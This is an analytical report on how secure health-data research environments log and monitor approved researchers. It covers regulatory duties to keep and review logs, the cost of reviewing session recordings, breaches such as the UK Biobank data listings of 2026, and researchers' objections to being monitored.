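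Working without seeing the data can also be slow. Of 25 requests in OpenSAFELY's event log that started between 4 and 12 September 2025, 11 failed. The log doesn't record why. Programs also fail on remote desktops, but a researcher there can often look at the row that caused the error and correct the code within a minute.

Some researchers find even a remote desktop too restrictive, and a job server would probably suit them even less. Jureidini and Nardo (2014) wrote *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* for a team re-examining GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The company had given the team access to the data, but the team considered the interface inadequate for an independent reanalysis.

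### Publishing the logs

Goldacre and Morley recommend that every secure data environment for health service records publish a detailed, live log of activity. At a minimum, it should list the person running the code and the datasets involved, and link to the legal basis for the work. Ideally it should also include the code, but not the results. If someone has a legitimate reason to run an analysis discreetly, the operator should log it as usual and publish the entry later. Goldacre and Morley also want operators to disclose their technical measures for preventing and detecting misuse.

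OpenSAFELY comes close to meeting this standard. The datasets are harder to find than the researcher's name, because request 22529 shows only that the job ran on TPP's server, and readers must check the code to learn which records it used. According to its front page, OpenSAFELY's jobs site links to "all the analytic code ever run". However, researchers may keep their code private until they share results, so until then outsiders may see the file names but not the contents. The article by Higgins and colleagues came out in November 2025, well over a year after Schaffer's request.

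Other operators have been slow to follow, and none of the ten services compared in the previous section announces a public log of sessions, queries or code. All of Us comes nearest, with a public list of researchers and their purposes, but the list does not show what they have done with the data. In his 2026 interview with Digital Health, Goldacre complained that he often finds nothing online about technical work in the health service except promotional posts and short slide decks. He was talking about technical documentation, but operators who don't publish that seem unlikely to publish their activity logs.

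An operator that uses remote desktops could still publish the researcher, project, dataset and time from its login and file-access records without disclosing anything about patients. This log would reveal much less than OpenSAFELY's, but it would cover most of the minimum that Goldacre and Morley set.

The effect of a public log is harder to establish. The Bennett Institute invites anyone to monitor its list of jobs, but this does not show that outsiders read the list closely enough to catch misuse. The institute counts the British Medical Association and the privacy campaign medConfidential among the platform's supporters, though they had other reasons to trust it, above all that researchers cannot browse the records.

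Publication also exposes the researchers, whose failed runs remain visible beside their names. Several entries from September 2025 have start times between one and three in the morning. Jobs wait in a queue, so a late start does not prove the researcher was still awake.

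## What rules require and how often logs are reviewed

Anyone can read OpenSAFELY's list of jobs, but most operators keep their logs private. If the only trace of a breach is in a private log, nobody will find it unless the operator's staff or software review the log. Regulators and data owners could require operators to do this, but the main British and European rules are much more specific about keeping logs than about reviewing them. Operators also publish little about how much they review.

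### Duties to keep logs and duties to read them

SATRE, the British specification, classes each item as mandatory, recommended or optional. Operators must record "usage data", such as the numbers of users, projects and datasets and the amount of data stored. A monthly spreadsheet of totals would probably be enough. SATRE only recommends that they record who accessed which dataset and when, and that they log changes to the input data. An operator could therefore meet the mandatory item without knowing who had opened the table of 5,000 patients. This is hard to reconcile with another mandatory item, which forbids shared accounts partly so that operators can log what each individual does.

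No item in SATRE requires anyone to read researchers' logs, although some of the wording could be read that way. Operators must audit their own organisation's compliance with standards, and they should regularly monitor the network for faulty settings and security weaknesses. SATRE also requires operators to meet their legal and contractual duties, so a data owner can require log review by contract.

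The *Trusted Research Environment Data Access Agreement Template* (2023), a British model contract, is stricter. The parties are the host, which runs the environment, and the organisation responsible for the researchers. Under clause 3.3, the host "shall monitor and audit" the researchers' use of the data, following a protocol in Annex 9. Annex 9 contains only a placeholder for the host's own protocol and a recommendation to publish it. The host must therefore review what researchers do, but it decides how often. A protocol of opening the logs only after a complaint might well satisfy the clause.

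Only the host and the researchers' organisation can enforce the contract, so if the host neglected its monitoring, only that organisation could complain under it. A patient or a separate data owner would have to rely on some other agreement or law. The eleven terms of use that researchers accept on screen do not mention monitoring, though researchers also confirm that they have read the full contract.

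Environments that give researchers access to government data under the Digital Economy Act 2017 need accreditation from the UK Statistics Authority. SATRE's *National Safe Haven* (2026), in which Scotland's National Safe Haven assesses itself against the specification, quotes many of the accreditation controls. Control I-5 requires logging and monitoring of user activities and security events "where appropriate", so an operator could argue that some activities need no log. The suggested evidence includes a site visit and screenshots of logs or monitoring dashboards, but a screenshot of a log doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed it before the assessor asked for evidence.

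Control C.1.2 goes further by requiring the operator to monitor the research in its environment and "identify and report any significant deviation from accredited project conditions". Of all these rules, it most clearly requires operators to compare what researchers do with what they were approved to do. Storing logs alone would not satisfy it, but an operator might comply without reading them, by checking exports or asking for progress reports. The control also sets no interval for monitoring.

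### Article 73 of the European Health Data Space Regulation

The European Health Data Space Regulation (EU 2025/327) sets up national bodies that issue permits for research on health records. Under Article 73, researchers with a permit may work on the records only in a secure environment that keeps "identifiable logs of access to and activities in the secure processing environment". The operator must keep these logs for as long as it takes to verify and audit all processing, and access logs for at least a year.

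The one-year minimum does not cover logs of activities, so an operator who thought three months long enough for an audit could argue for deleting them after that. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to all logs, but it is non-binding advice from an EU-funded project, meant for national authorities and the European Commission. A year is short for some investigations, but most of the services compared earlier set no period at all. The health data themselves must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, so an access log may be kept longer than the file it refers to.

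Article 73 also requires regular audits of the environments, some of them by outsiders. Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend a full internal audit at least once a year and an external one at least every three years. An auditor would test whether the logging works, and might open a few entries to do so, but would not be looking for researchers who have broken the rules. The closest advice Lehväslaiho and colleagues give on finding such researchers is a reference to ISO/IEC 27002, an international security standard that calls for "regular" review of logs to detect anomalies, which could mean hourly or yearly.

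According to the encyclopaedia entry *European Health Data Space*, the regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on research use, including Article 73's logging duties, apply only from March 2029. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set detailed technical requirements, and it will have to decide how broadly to interpret "activities".

On a literal reading, operators would have to record every action a researcher takes. Lehväslaiho and colleagues call this duty "highly contentious" and know of very few services that do it. They object on privacy grounds, and because the logs would be huge and a graphical program can do a lot in memory without leaving a useful trace. In their own list of requirements, they interpret the duty more narrowly, as logging key actions such as data access, processing and administrative work. File-access and command logs would probably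 satisfy this narrower reading, whereas operators following the literal one would be pushed towards keystroke logs and video. Several of them work for organisations that run secure environments, so they should know what is usual, but their employers would also have to pay for the fuller logs.

Lehväslaiho and colleagues would also apply only general access monitoring to staff at the national bodies who prepare the data before researchers receive it. The data sometimes still contain personal details at this stage, and Article 73's clause on logs makes no exception for this work.

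| Rule | Must the operator keep logs? | Must anyone read them? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATRE | Totals of usage are mandatory; who accessed which dataset is recommended | No | Not applicable |
| Template contract | Implied by the duty to monitor and audit | The host must monitor and audit use, by its own protocol | Left to Annex 9 |
| Digital Economy Act accreditation | Yes, "where appropriate" | The operator must monitor research, by a method it chooses | No interval in the controls quoted above |
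| Article 73 | Yes, for both access and activities | Auditors must be able to use them; no explicit duty to search them for misuse | Regular audits of the environment |

### What operators do with the logs

Software can check every log entry against set rules and alert staff when one matches. Staff can also review a sample of the logs on a schedule, or check them only when something seems suspicious. An operator that promises "monitoring" could be doing any of these.

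Automated alerts are the cheapest way to cover every session, and many operators probably have some. ISO 27001, a security standard that several British operators follow, requires organisations to monitor their networks, systems and applications for "anomalous behaviour". A login log is enough for an alert about a connection from abroad or a burst of wrong passwords. An alert about a researcher opening data outside her project requires a prompt record of who opens which data.

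Two Scottish operators admit to weaknesses in how they record who accesses which dataset. In July 2026 the National Safe Haven gave itself 1 out of 2 for this record, compared with 2 for its usage totals. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre also gave itself 1 and commented that the record "can be improved with realtime logging". It cited asset management as evidence, which suggests that it relied at least partly on a register of the datasets it holds. Such a register would not show when a researcher opened a file. An earlier self-assessment by the Health Informatics Centre contains the same mark and comment, along with a 0 for logging changes to input data. Because operators mark themselves, a 2 is weak evidence that a control works. The low marks are easier to believe because operators have little reason to invent a shortcoming.

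The clearest account of routine sampling comes from the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), led by the University of Bristol. Its environment holds de-identified data on participants in long-running population studies. *UK LLC Audit Policy* (Evans, 2022; last updated April 2024) calls for spot audits "at least once a year". Among other things, staff check that researchers have valid accreditation, that their analyses fall within the approved project, and that their code does not try to make participants easier to identify.

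Under UK LLC's *Rules for researchers* (2025), staff read researchers' syntax files, which contain the saved instructions for their statistical programs. Staff compare the variables used in functions, tables and charts with the project documents. If something doesn't match, they write to the project's main applicant and copy in the security team, which can refer a breach to the UK Statistics Authority's accreditation panel. UK LLC may suspend access until the researcher has resolved the problem.

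UK LLC's audits are routine reviews, since staff read the work of people nobody suspects. UK LLC is accredited under the Digital Economy Act, and the audits look like a sensible way to meet control C.1.2. But staff read code, and the rules don't list screen recordings or file-access logs among the things staff examine, so the analyst who scrolled through patient records for ten minutes would probably pass the audit.

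"At least once a year" also doesn't specify how many projects staff must audit. They might audit every project annually, or only one. Evans is more exact about UK LLC's own organisation. At least once every three years, auditors must audit every operational team and every supplier that doesn't qualify for an exemption. There is no equivalent commitment for research projects. The policy does provide for UK LLC to reconsider, after finding a breach, how often it holds spot audits.

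The audit procedure at the Health Informatics Centre in Dundee is vaguer still. Under *Information Security Management System (ISMS) Audit*, staff schedule audits "based on their frequency requirements", and the auditors may review documents and interview people.

Neither this procedure, UK LLC's policy nor the National Safe Haven's self-assessment states what share of projects, sessions or log entries staff review in a given period. Other operators may publish this figure, and these three may review far more than they announce. But a data owner could not use these documents to compare how much the three operators review, and a researcher could not work out how likely she was to be checked.

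A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. In its earlier self-assessment, the Health Informatics Centre said that one dedicated person was not enough for information governance, and that regular reporting on its performance would need more resources. An operator with too few staff has good reason not to commit to reviewing a set number of logs.

Reviewing logs only after a suspicion arises needs the fewest staff. ONS's keystroke log, as the Goldacre Review described it, is an example. The duties are also firmer for this kind of review. Under the template contract, a host that suspects a breach must immediately suspend access for one or more researchers and investigate fully. Lehväslaiho and colleagues propose a mixture, in which the operator would do basic monitoring of the logs and pass significant findings to the national body to investigate. They also propose keeping every exported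 file for a long time, so that staff can check it if doubts arise later.

An operator that reviews logs only when it suspects misuse needs something other than log review to raise that suspicion, such as an alert, a colleague's report or the researcher's own admission. The template contract relies heavily on self-reporting. It requires the researchers' organisation to report unauthorised access within 12 hours of becoming aware of it.

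### What official audits can establish

An outside auditor could check how often staff open the logs, for example by asking for the log viewer's access history, but the controls that the National Safe Haven quotes don't require this. An assessor for the Digital Economy Act may inspect dashboards and staff guidance and look for evidence of internal and external security reviews. An operator could pass all of these checks even if staff rarely opened the logs.

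Other organisations nevertheless rely on certification. UK LLC, for example, may excuse an outside supplier from its own audits if the supplier has both ISO 27001 certification and Digital Economy Act accreditation covering the relevant work. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate inspections of passwords, backups and staff training, but certification is weaker evidence that someone at the supplier reads the activity logs.

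The European rules may lead to official figures. Each national body will have to publish a report every two years that includes information on its audits of researchers and on whether the environments comply. If the reports give the numbers of both audits and active projects, readers will be able to calculate an audit rate, which they cannot do now.

SATRE recommends that operators publish details of breaches and near misses. The Health Informatics Centre scored itself 0 on this in its earlier self-assessment. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a year with no reported incidents means that researchers behaved well or that nobody checked.

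### The cost of watching recordings

A rough calculation shows why an operator that recorded every screen would be unlikely to have people watch it all. ONS's *The future of the Secure Research Service*, an undated bulletin to users, reports about 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom around 1,500 are working on projects at any given time. The rest of the calculation uses assumptions, and it does not describe what ONS does:

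- Each active researcher spends 10 hours a week in the environment.
- The operator records the screen throughout.
- Reviewers watch at eight times normal speed.
- A full-time reviewer watches for 37.5 hours a week, with no allowance for leave, breaks or following up what they find.

The researchers would produce 15,000 hours of video a week. Watching it at eight times normal speed would take 1,875 hours of staff time a week, or 50 full-time posts, which is one reviewer for every 30 researchers. Watching it at normal speed would take 400 posts. Eight times normal speed is a generous assumption, because ten minutes of scrolling through patient records would go by in 75 seconds.

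Watching a random 1% of sessions instead would take half a staff post. This would be a poor way to catch someone who looked up a neighbour once, because that session would have only a 1% chance of being watched. It would be a fair way to catch repeated misuse. If a researcher misused the data in 100 separate sessions, the chance that staff watched at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

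These are the chances that a reviewer sees the session, and the reviewer must still recognise the misuse. If reviewers recognised it half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 0.5% for one session and about 39% for 100 sessions.

Reviewing a small sample of sessions could do more for deterrence. If a researcher logs in five times a week for 46 weeks a year and staff watch a random 1% of all sessions, there is a 90% chance that they watch at least one of that researcher's 230 sessions. The operator could then truthfully tell regular users that staff would probably watch some of their work each year, at the cost of half a post.

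| What staff review | Full-time posts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All video at normal speed | 400 | Every session |
| All video at eight times normal speed | 50 | Every session |
| Random 5% of sessions, at eight times normal speed | 2.5 | 5% chance for one session; 99% for at least one of 100 |
| Random 1% of sessions, at eight times normal speed | 0.5 | 1% chance for one session; 63% for at least one of 100 |
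| Code from every project, once a year | About 2 | Every project, but only what researchers did in code |

The last row assumes an audit like UK LLC's, taking half a day (four hours), for each of the 868 projects that ONS reported in July 2026. That comes to 3,472 hours a year, or just under two posts on the same working week. In less time than it would take to watch 5% of the video, staff could check whether every project had kept to its approved purpose, but they would miss anything a researcher had done by hand.

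Instead of choosing sessions at random, the operator could use software to pick out sessions for people to watch. Login and file-access logs are easy to search, and the software could use them to find, for example, sessions in which a researcher opened a patient-level file and then ran no commands for an hour. If the 1% of sessions that the software picked contained a fifth of all misuse, the same half post would have a 20% chance of covering any given instance.

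Software could also scan all the video, leaving staff to check only the sessions it flagged. The staff time needed would depend on the number of false alarms. If sessions lasted two hours on average, there would be 7,500 a week. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give reviewers 75 sessions, or 150 hours of video, to watch, which would again take half a post.

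## Known breaches by approved researchers and how they were found

The estimates of how much misuse reviewers would catch depend on assumed detection rates. Known breaches can help check those assumptions, because an investigation usually establishes who or what first detected the breach. The oversight committee's report from UK Biobank (2026), a British health study with 500,000 volunteers, describes one case in unusual detail. UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that people were offering its data for sale.

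### Penalties and the incentive to own up

The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) classes breaches as procedural, civil or criminal. For the confidential data in SecureLab, working from an unsuitable place and copying figures from the screen to take them away are both procedural breaches. Sharing the data with someone unauthorised is a civil or criminal offence.

Penalties start with retraining and rise through suspensions of 4, 6 and 12 months to a permanent ban. A researcher who shares confidential data with an unauthorised person permanently loses funding from the Economic and Social Research Council, the main British funder of social science, and access to all its data services. Her university loses both for five years.

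The service deals more harshly with deliberate breaches that it or someone else discovers than with accidents that researchers report themselves. It also warns users that the Office for National Statistics will seek to prosecute every breach of the statistics law, except unintentional disclosures that the researcher reported and cases with an unambiguous defence of "reasonable belief". The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Using DataLab responsibly* (2021) tells researchers who suspect a breach, by themselves or a teammate, to stop and email the Bureau as soon as possible.

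These incentives affect which breaches operators hear about. A researcher who mistakenly emailed an unchecked table to a co-author has good reason to report it, while one who sold a dataset has none. The penalty for the whole university gives colleagues a reason to stop someone from sharing data, but also a reason to keep quiet if she already has. Neither document gives the number of breaches or describes how they were found.

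### The UK Biobank listings of April 2026

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data without names or other direct identifiers. In 2021 it opened an online platform to all of them, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the default and blocked downloads of its own data files. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether these files contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system, which was not yet ready.

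On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. A second anonymous email followed after the story reached the press.

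| Institution | What happened | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate not registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported records and listed them for sale | Anonymous email | Hospital banned |
| Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals | A listing showed identifiers from their joint project, but the dataset behind it matched a project at another hospital | UK Biobank's search after the email | Both banned, subject to the investigation |
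| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account, exported records and listed them | The same search | Hospital banned |
| Soochow University | A screenshot from its project appeared in a training company's materials | Second anonymous email | Demand for removal, deletion and an explanation |

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The British data protection regulator opened a criminal inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence.

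The British government first said that the data had come through "legitimate" channels, and UK Biobank's chief scientist blamed "rogue researchers", according to TechRepublic's *UK Biobank Data of 500K Listed for Sale in China*. But the hospitals later said that in two of the three cases, the person who exported the data was not allowed on the platform and had used an approved researcher's account. A login log would have shown the approved researcher at work. UK Biobank had added multi-factor authentication after earlier security alerts, but an account holder who lends a password can also pass on the code. The report does not establish whether the account holders shared their logins or had them stolen.

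UK Biobank traced the leaks using the leaked data. In the Second Xiangya case, staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots from the seller and matched them to an approved project. In the Chao-Yang case, they needed only the participants' coded identifiers in a screenshot to find the project. UK Biobank evidently gives each project different identifiers, so a leaked copy can be traced to its project however it left the platform. But the identifiers reveal only the project, and UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals to name a person.

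### What the logs contributed

The logs played no part in the discovery, as far as UK Biobank's report shows. The company that runs the platform monitors usage and sends alerts about suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only "after the event". The report doesn't mention an alert about any of these exports. An alert based on file size would be difficult to design, because the legitimate results of a genetic study can run to millions of rows, more than a table with one row for each participant.

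UK Biobank also paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but the search missed the listings too. The independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that, without the tip-off, UK Biobank might not have known about the sale.

The logs could still help reconstruct what happened. By June, UK Biobank had obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and begun to review them, though it warned that they might be incomplete. Its account of the breach relied heavily on explanations from the hospitals that it could not verify. For example, the postgraduate confessed that the data came from the platform, but the Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data to its own computers under the older rules. A record of a large export from the colleague's account would support the confession. The review might also reveal similar exports by people who never advertised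 the data on a public website.

In May, a member of the House of Lords asked what logs the platform kept of downloaded files, how detailed those logs were, and how often anyone audited them. *UK Biobank* (Merron, 2026), the government's reply in June, listed the measures taken since the breach but answered none of the three questions.

The late discovery disrupted the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopped all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Its chief executive set out a plan in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) to let them back in stages from September. They would not be able to download results at first. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. But in mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen the platform,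 although an outside security firm had cleared it, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

The oversight committee probably goes too far in expecting output checks to make this kind of breach impossible, because someone could disguise records as results well enough to fool a checker. But a table of half a million participants would be hard to disguise, and a checker would see it before it left the secure environment.

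### Copies downloaded under the older rules

Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download participants' data. About 1,200 unfinished projects still held copies in April 2026. Around 700 institutions had failed to confirm deleting theirs, and about 200 had exemptions from the rule against new downloads. A month earlier, the privacy campaign medConfidential had asked in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) why UK Biobank would not let participants see which projects were exempt.

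The platform's logs do not cover this work, because researchers do it on their own institutions' computers. UK Biobank can ask them to confirm that they have deleted the data and has a contractual right to audit them, but an audit may not find a copy that someone has moved to a private drive.

Careless exposure of these copies most commonly involves GitHub, the code-sharing website. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have accidentally posted participants' data with it. UK Biobank automatically searches code repositories every day so that it can have such data removed. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has also required researchers to run a checking tool on new files since 30 April 2026, and those who break the policy risk a permanent ban.

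These searches work because the mistake is public and the researcher isn't trying to hide it. They wouldn't catch someone selling data privately, who would leave nothing on GitHub. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, discuss the April incident and argue that audit logs and other technical safeguards must be linked to institutions' accountability for what happens to data later. UK Biobank's bans partly do this, since a hospital can lose access because of one employee.

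### Ritchie's review of home access

Before the UK Biobank case, Ritchie's review of other British services, *Home and remote access* (2024), had been much more reassuring. It drew on interviews with secure data services in 2022, after the pandemic had led many of them to let researchers work from home. The services told him that researchers generally followed instructions and that no risks to confidentiality had been reported. Ritchie, an economist who specialises in access to confidential data, concluded that remote and home working had greatly increased productivity "with no evidence for an increase in risk". He recommended making home access the default and requiring data owners to justify any stricter conditions.

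The services had years of experience with these researchers. Most of the large British social science services also check outputs, which UK Biobank did not, so a leak on the scale of the Xianyu listings would have been much harder at those services. But the evidence came mainly from operators, who could report only the breaches they knew about. Ritchie did not formally interview researchers for the review, though he knew their views from other work.

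Ritchie also found no evidence on how well researchers kept to the rules about where they could work. He thought they might well ignore a rule that tied them to one address, because it would seem overcautious to someone with a secure connection elsewhere. Working from a place the rules don't allow is one of the main new risks of home working, but the services had little means of observing it because their logs often show only the university's address.

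Ritchie later reviewed a pilot in which researchers used DataLab from outside Australia. In the November 2025 executive summary, published by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, he reported that the pilot had identified few genuinely new risks and that the Bureau's systems gave meaningful protection. The summary contains no count of breaches, and he recommended that the Bureau cite evidence for its risk assessments. His findings agree with those from Britain but are not independent support for them, because he reached both.

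### Protocol violations at an established archive

*Beyond Legal Frameworks and Security Controls for Accessing Confidential Survey Data* (Pienta, Jang and Levenstein, 2023) reports that breaches of restricted data had been rare at ICPSR, the Michigan archive where all three worked, but that minor violations were more frequent and deserved attention. Typical violations of data agreements include sharing a password with an unauthorised colleague, using the data on a networked computer, and failing to tell the archive about a move to another institution.

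They give no numbers and do not explain how ICPSR discovered the violations. They were also arguing for more training and for a new ICPSR scheme, the Researcher Passport, which would be more useful if violations were common. Still, an archive has little reason to invent problems with its own users. Some of the violations, such as using a networked computer, involve data that researchers keep on their own machines, so they may be weak evidence of how researchers behave inside ICPSR's enclave.

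Ritchie's findings and those of Pienta and colleagues can both be true, because the British services were describing risks to confidentiality, while the Michigan archive was also counting broken procedures that might never have exposed anyone. But an operator that counts only confirmed leaks will miss the lapses that make them possible. At Second Xiangya and Tongji, people got in to take the data by using a colleague's account, a violation that an archive might regard as minor.

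### Screen sharing

A researcher on a video call can share her remote desktop window with a colleague. This discloses confidential data unless the colleague is an approved member of the project, who could see the same data by logging in himself. The service's records would look the same in both cases, even if they included video of the whole session, because the call runs on her own computer.

Ritchie found that all the British services offering remote desktops allowed accredited researchers to share screens with each other, but none had a formal policy on it. He described the prevailing approach in 2024 as "don't ask, don't tell". The services expected researchers to share screens even if it was banned, because it made them much more productive. In Ritchie's words, the services were "not foolish enough" to forbid something valuable that "they couldn't monitor or control".

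Screen sharing also has a security benefit. Colleagues can discuss a draft table without exporting it first, so staff have fewer outputs to check and less material leaves the environment. Ritchie argues that researchers protect the practice because they know they could lose it. This is plausible, but a service can't confirm it without observing the calls.

Without a specific rule, a service also has no breaches to count. A researcher who showed patient records to an unapproved colleague would break the general ban on disclosure, but one who carelessly shared her screen while someone else was in her colleague's room might not appear in any statistics.

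The Australian Bureau of Statistics bars researchers from sharing their screens through outside software, but lets them use LabLink, a tool inside DataLab, with approved members of the same project. This gives them a permitted way to work together and removes most of the excuse for using anything else. The Bureau would still find it hard to detect an ordinary video call. Ritchie's Australian review recommended allowing standard meeting tools and regulating their use.

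### Why a low count is ambiguous

The number of breaches an operator finds depends on how many researchers commit and what share of those it detects. A service that reports five breaches in a year may have caught all that occurred, 10% of 50, or 1% of 500.

Even if the true number of breaches is low, the cause may be good behaviour or deterrence, and it is not possible to tell which from the count alone. Switching off recording would save the operator money. It would lead to more breaches if some researchers hold back only because they think someone is watching, but not if they have no wish to misuse data.

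In British hospitals, where the people involved are mostly staff using patient records for their jobs, the number of breaches counted depends heavily on who counts them. NHS trusts investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data from 2021 onwards but referred only 409, about one in seven, to the data protection regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Monitoring also varied between trusts, so a trust with few cases may have had careful staff or may have done little checking. Similarly, a secure data environment that improves its monitoring should expect its count to rise, and might look worse than one that does no checking.

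### Data that would separate the explanations

Random audits would help estimate how many breaches researchers commit. If staff examined 300 randomly chosen sessions and found no breach, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions contained one, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If staff recognised only half of all breaches, the limit would be about 2%. An operator would need to publish how many sessions it examined as well as how many breaches it found, because "no breaches" means little without the sample size.

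An operator could estimate the share of breaches it detects by staging some without warning the reviewers. If staff planted 50 suspicious exports and the reviewers caught 10, the detection rate for that kind of export would be about 20%, and five detected real cases would suggest a true total of around 25. The rate would not apply to other kinds of misuse, such as photographing the screen.

Operators could also publish how each breach was discovered. Suppose log review found 20 breaches, colleagues and outsiders reported 10, and two were on both lists. Log review would then have found 20% of the breaches that people reported. If it found the same share of all breaches, the total would be about 100. That assumption may be wrong, because people may mostly report honest mistakes while log reviewers look for large exports. Even so, the list of sources would be informative. At UK Biobank, outsiders'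 emails, rather than monitoring, led to the discovery of every case in the table.

Deterrence is harder to measure because it requires comparing researchers who expect to be watched with similar researchers who do not. An operator that planned to introduce session recording could start with a random half of its projects, tell those researchers about it, and audit both halves in the same way. A lower breach rate in the recorded half would be evidence of deterrence. Comparing SURE projects with and without its optional keystroke logging would be a poor test if data owners request logging mainly for their most sensitive projects.

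Researchers may be the best source of information about conduct that leaves no trace on the server. An anonymous survey could ask how often they had shared a screen with someone outside the project, worked from an unapproved place or used a colleague's login. Some would lie, and those who had sold data would probably not reply. But many might admit to everyday lapses, especially if the survey came from an organisation with no power to suspend them.

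## Researchers' objections and the law on workplace monitoring

There is very little direct evidence on whether researchers mind being recorded, because the published surveys covered other topics. An anonymous survey could also include a question on what researchers think of it.

### What researchers have said

Between July and September 2024, the Economic and Social Research Council ran a ten-minute online survey of people who use British secure data environments. It aimed to learn how researchers get access to data, use software and retrieve their results (ESRC, 2024). *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) presents the main findings, none of which concerns session recording, but does not give the number of respondents. Many researchers believed that getting access took more than 12 months. They were increasingly frustrated by the shortage of computing power, and they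 found the procedures for bringing files in and taking results out unclear and bureaucratic. Over 80% valued their training.

It is also missing from UK TRE's *TRE Satellite Event notes*, which list what people at a 2022 workshop saw as barriers to using these environments, such as unfamiliar software and extra approvals. The researchers whose views Ritchie passed on complained about slow university paperwork, having to use a university laptop, and the uneven spread of SafePods. These rooms have security cameras and biometric locks, but neither is among the complaints he lists.

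One focus group was more relevant because its members worked in DataLab, where the privacy notice warns that activity may be recorded. *Focus Group Discussion Transcripts* reproduces a conversation of about 55 minutes among five analysts and five advisers on a South Australian project that used business data. The facilitator, who helped run the project and was writing a doctoral thesis on it, asked what the data were good for, what could be improved and how well the organisations had worked together. Nobody mentioned being recorded. One adviser had first sought access to the data about ten years earlier. Another hoped that the group could show it was trustworthy and so be given more confidential data. People who value access this much have little reason to complain about monitoring, especially to someone who helped run the project.

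This silence is not evidence that researchers accept being recorded. None of these exercises seems to have asked about recording, and many services describe it so vaguely that their users may not know whether it happens. Researchers who object strongly may also have chosen other data. Kavianpour and colleagues concluded that programs that record researchers' behaviour are useful for reducing misuse, but they interviewed mainly the technical teams who run the environments and did not ask the researchers.

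There is much more evidence about employees in general. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. In a survey that the UK's data protection regulator published in 2023, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. But most workplace monitoring measures how much people work, whereas a data service monitors researchers to protect patients or taxpayers, which researchers may well consider a better reason.

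The objections below come from what the records contain, from people who have run data services, and from disputes between employees and employers. Nobody has measured how many researchers share them.

### Passwords, unpublished ideas and the home

A keystroke log can capture text that has nothing to do with the data. A researcher with the remote desktop open beside her email may type her bank password or part of a message to her partner into the wrong window. The service would then hold a copy even if she deleted the text at once.

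The service can reply that it will rarely record private information by accident. Most environments block the internet, so a researcher can't read her email or send messages inside the remote desktop, and software on the server records only what happens in that window. This reply is convincing for video, which would normally show little except her work. It is weaker for keystrokes, since a single mistyped password is enough to cause harm. It fails if the service installs monitoring software on her own laptop, because that software could record everything else she does there.

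Recordings can also reveal unpublished ideas. A competitor who saw a researcher's failed regressions and half-finished tables could learn which hypothesis she was testing months before she published. This worry is plausible because some data services belong to universities whose staff do research in the same field.

Staff at most services already see unpublished results when they check outputs, and a service can point out that researchers have tolerated this for years. But a recording shows more than an output check does, because it includes every idea a researcher tried and dropped as well as the results she decided to take out. A service can bind staff to secrecy, as the French centre CASD does, but this rule is hard to enforce if the service doesn't log who has watched the recording.

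Before the pandemic, according to ADR UK's *Access to secure data during the Covid-19 pandemic*, researchers could sometimes use data only on monitored computers in secure locations. When they began working from home, any recording of their sessions took place there too. Video of the remote desktop doesn't show the room, but the times of logins and pauses can reveal when someone sleeps, looks after children or works through an illness. A webcam would be far more intrusive, because it could film family members who hadn't agreed to it.

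For many researchers, a secure room is not much of an alternative to working from home, though a service may offer it to anyone who dislikes the conditions of home access. Ritchie counted 21 SafePods in Britain, open from 10 to 4 on weekdays and sometimes booked up weeks ahead. The people who gain most from home access include disabled researchers and those short of time, and they are the least able to give it up. A service would do better to record only what happens on the server, and not the researcher's room.

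### Exploration, performance and trust

Good analysts follow hunches, and doing so can look odd on a recording. An analyst who has noticed a cluster of strange values may want to scroll through individual patients' records to see what went wrong. If she expects a reviewer to ask why, she may drop the idea or delete the outliers by a fixed rule, which would make the research worse without making any patient safer.

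There is no direct test of this effect among users of secure data environments. OpenSAFELY gives some reason to doubt that it is large, since researchers use the service heavily even though it publishes their names and failed runs. But people who dislike working in public may have avoided OpenSAFELY, and a log of requests doesn't include analyses that researchers were afraid to try. A service can also argue that recordings protect honest researchers. If someone accused an analyst of looking up a neighbour, the video might show that she had gone straight to a patient whose age was entered as 212 and corrected it. The recording can help her only if the service still has it when the accusation is made.

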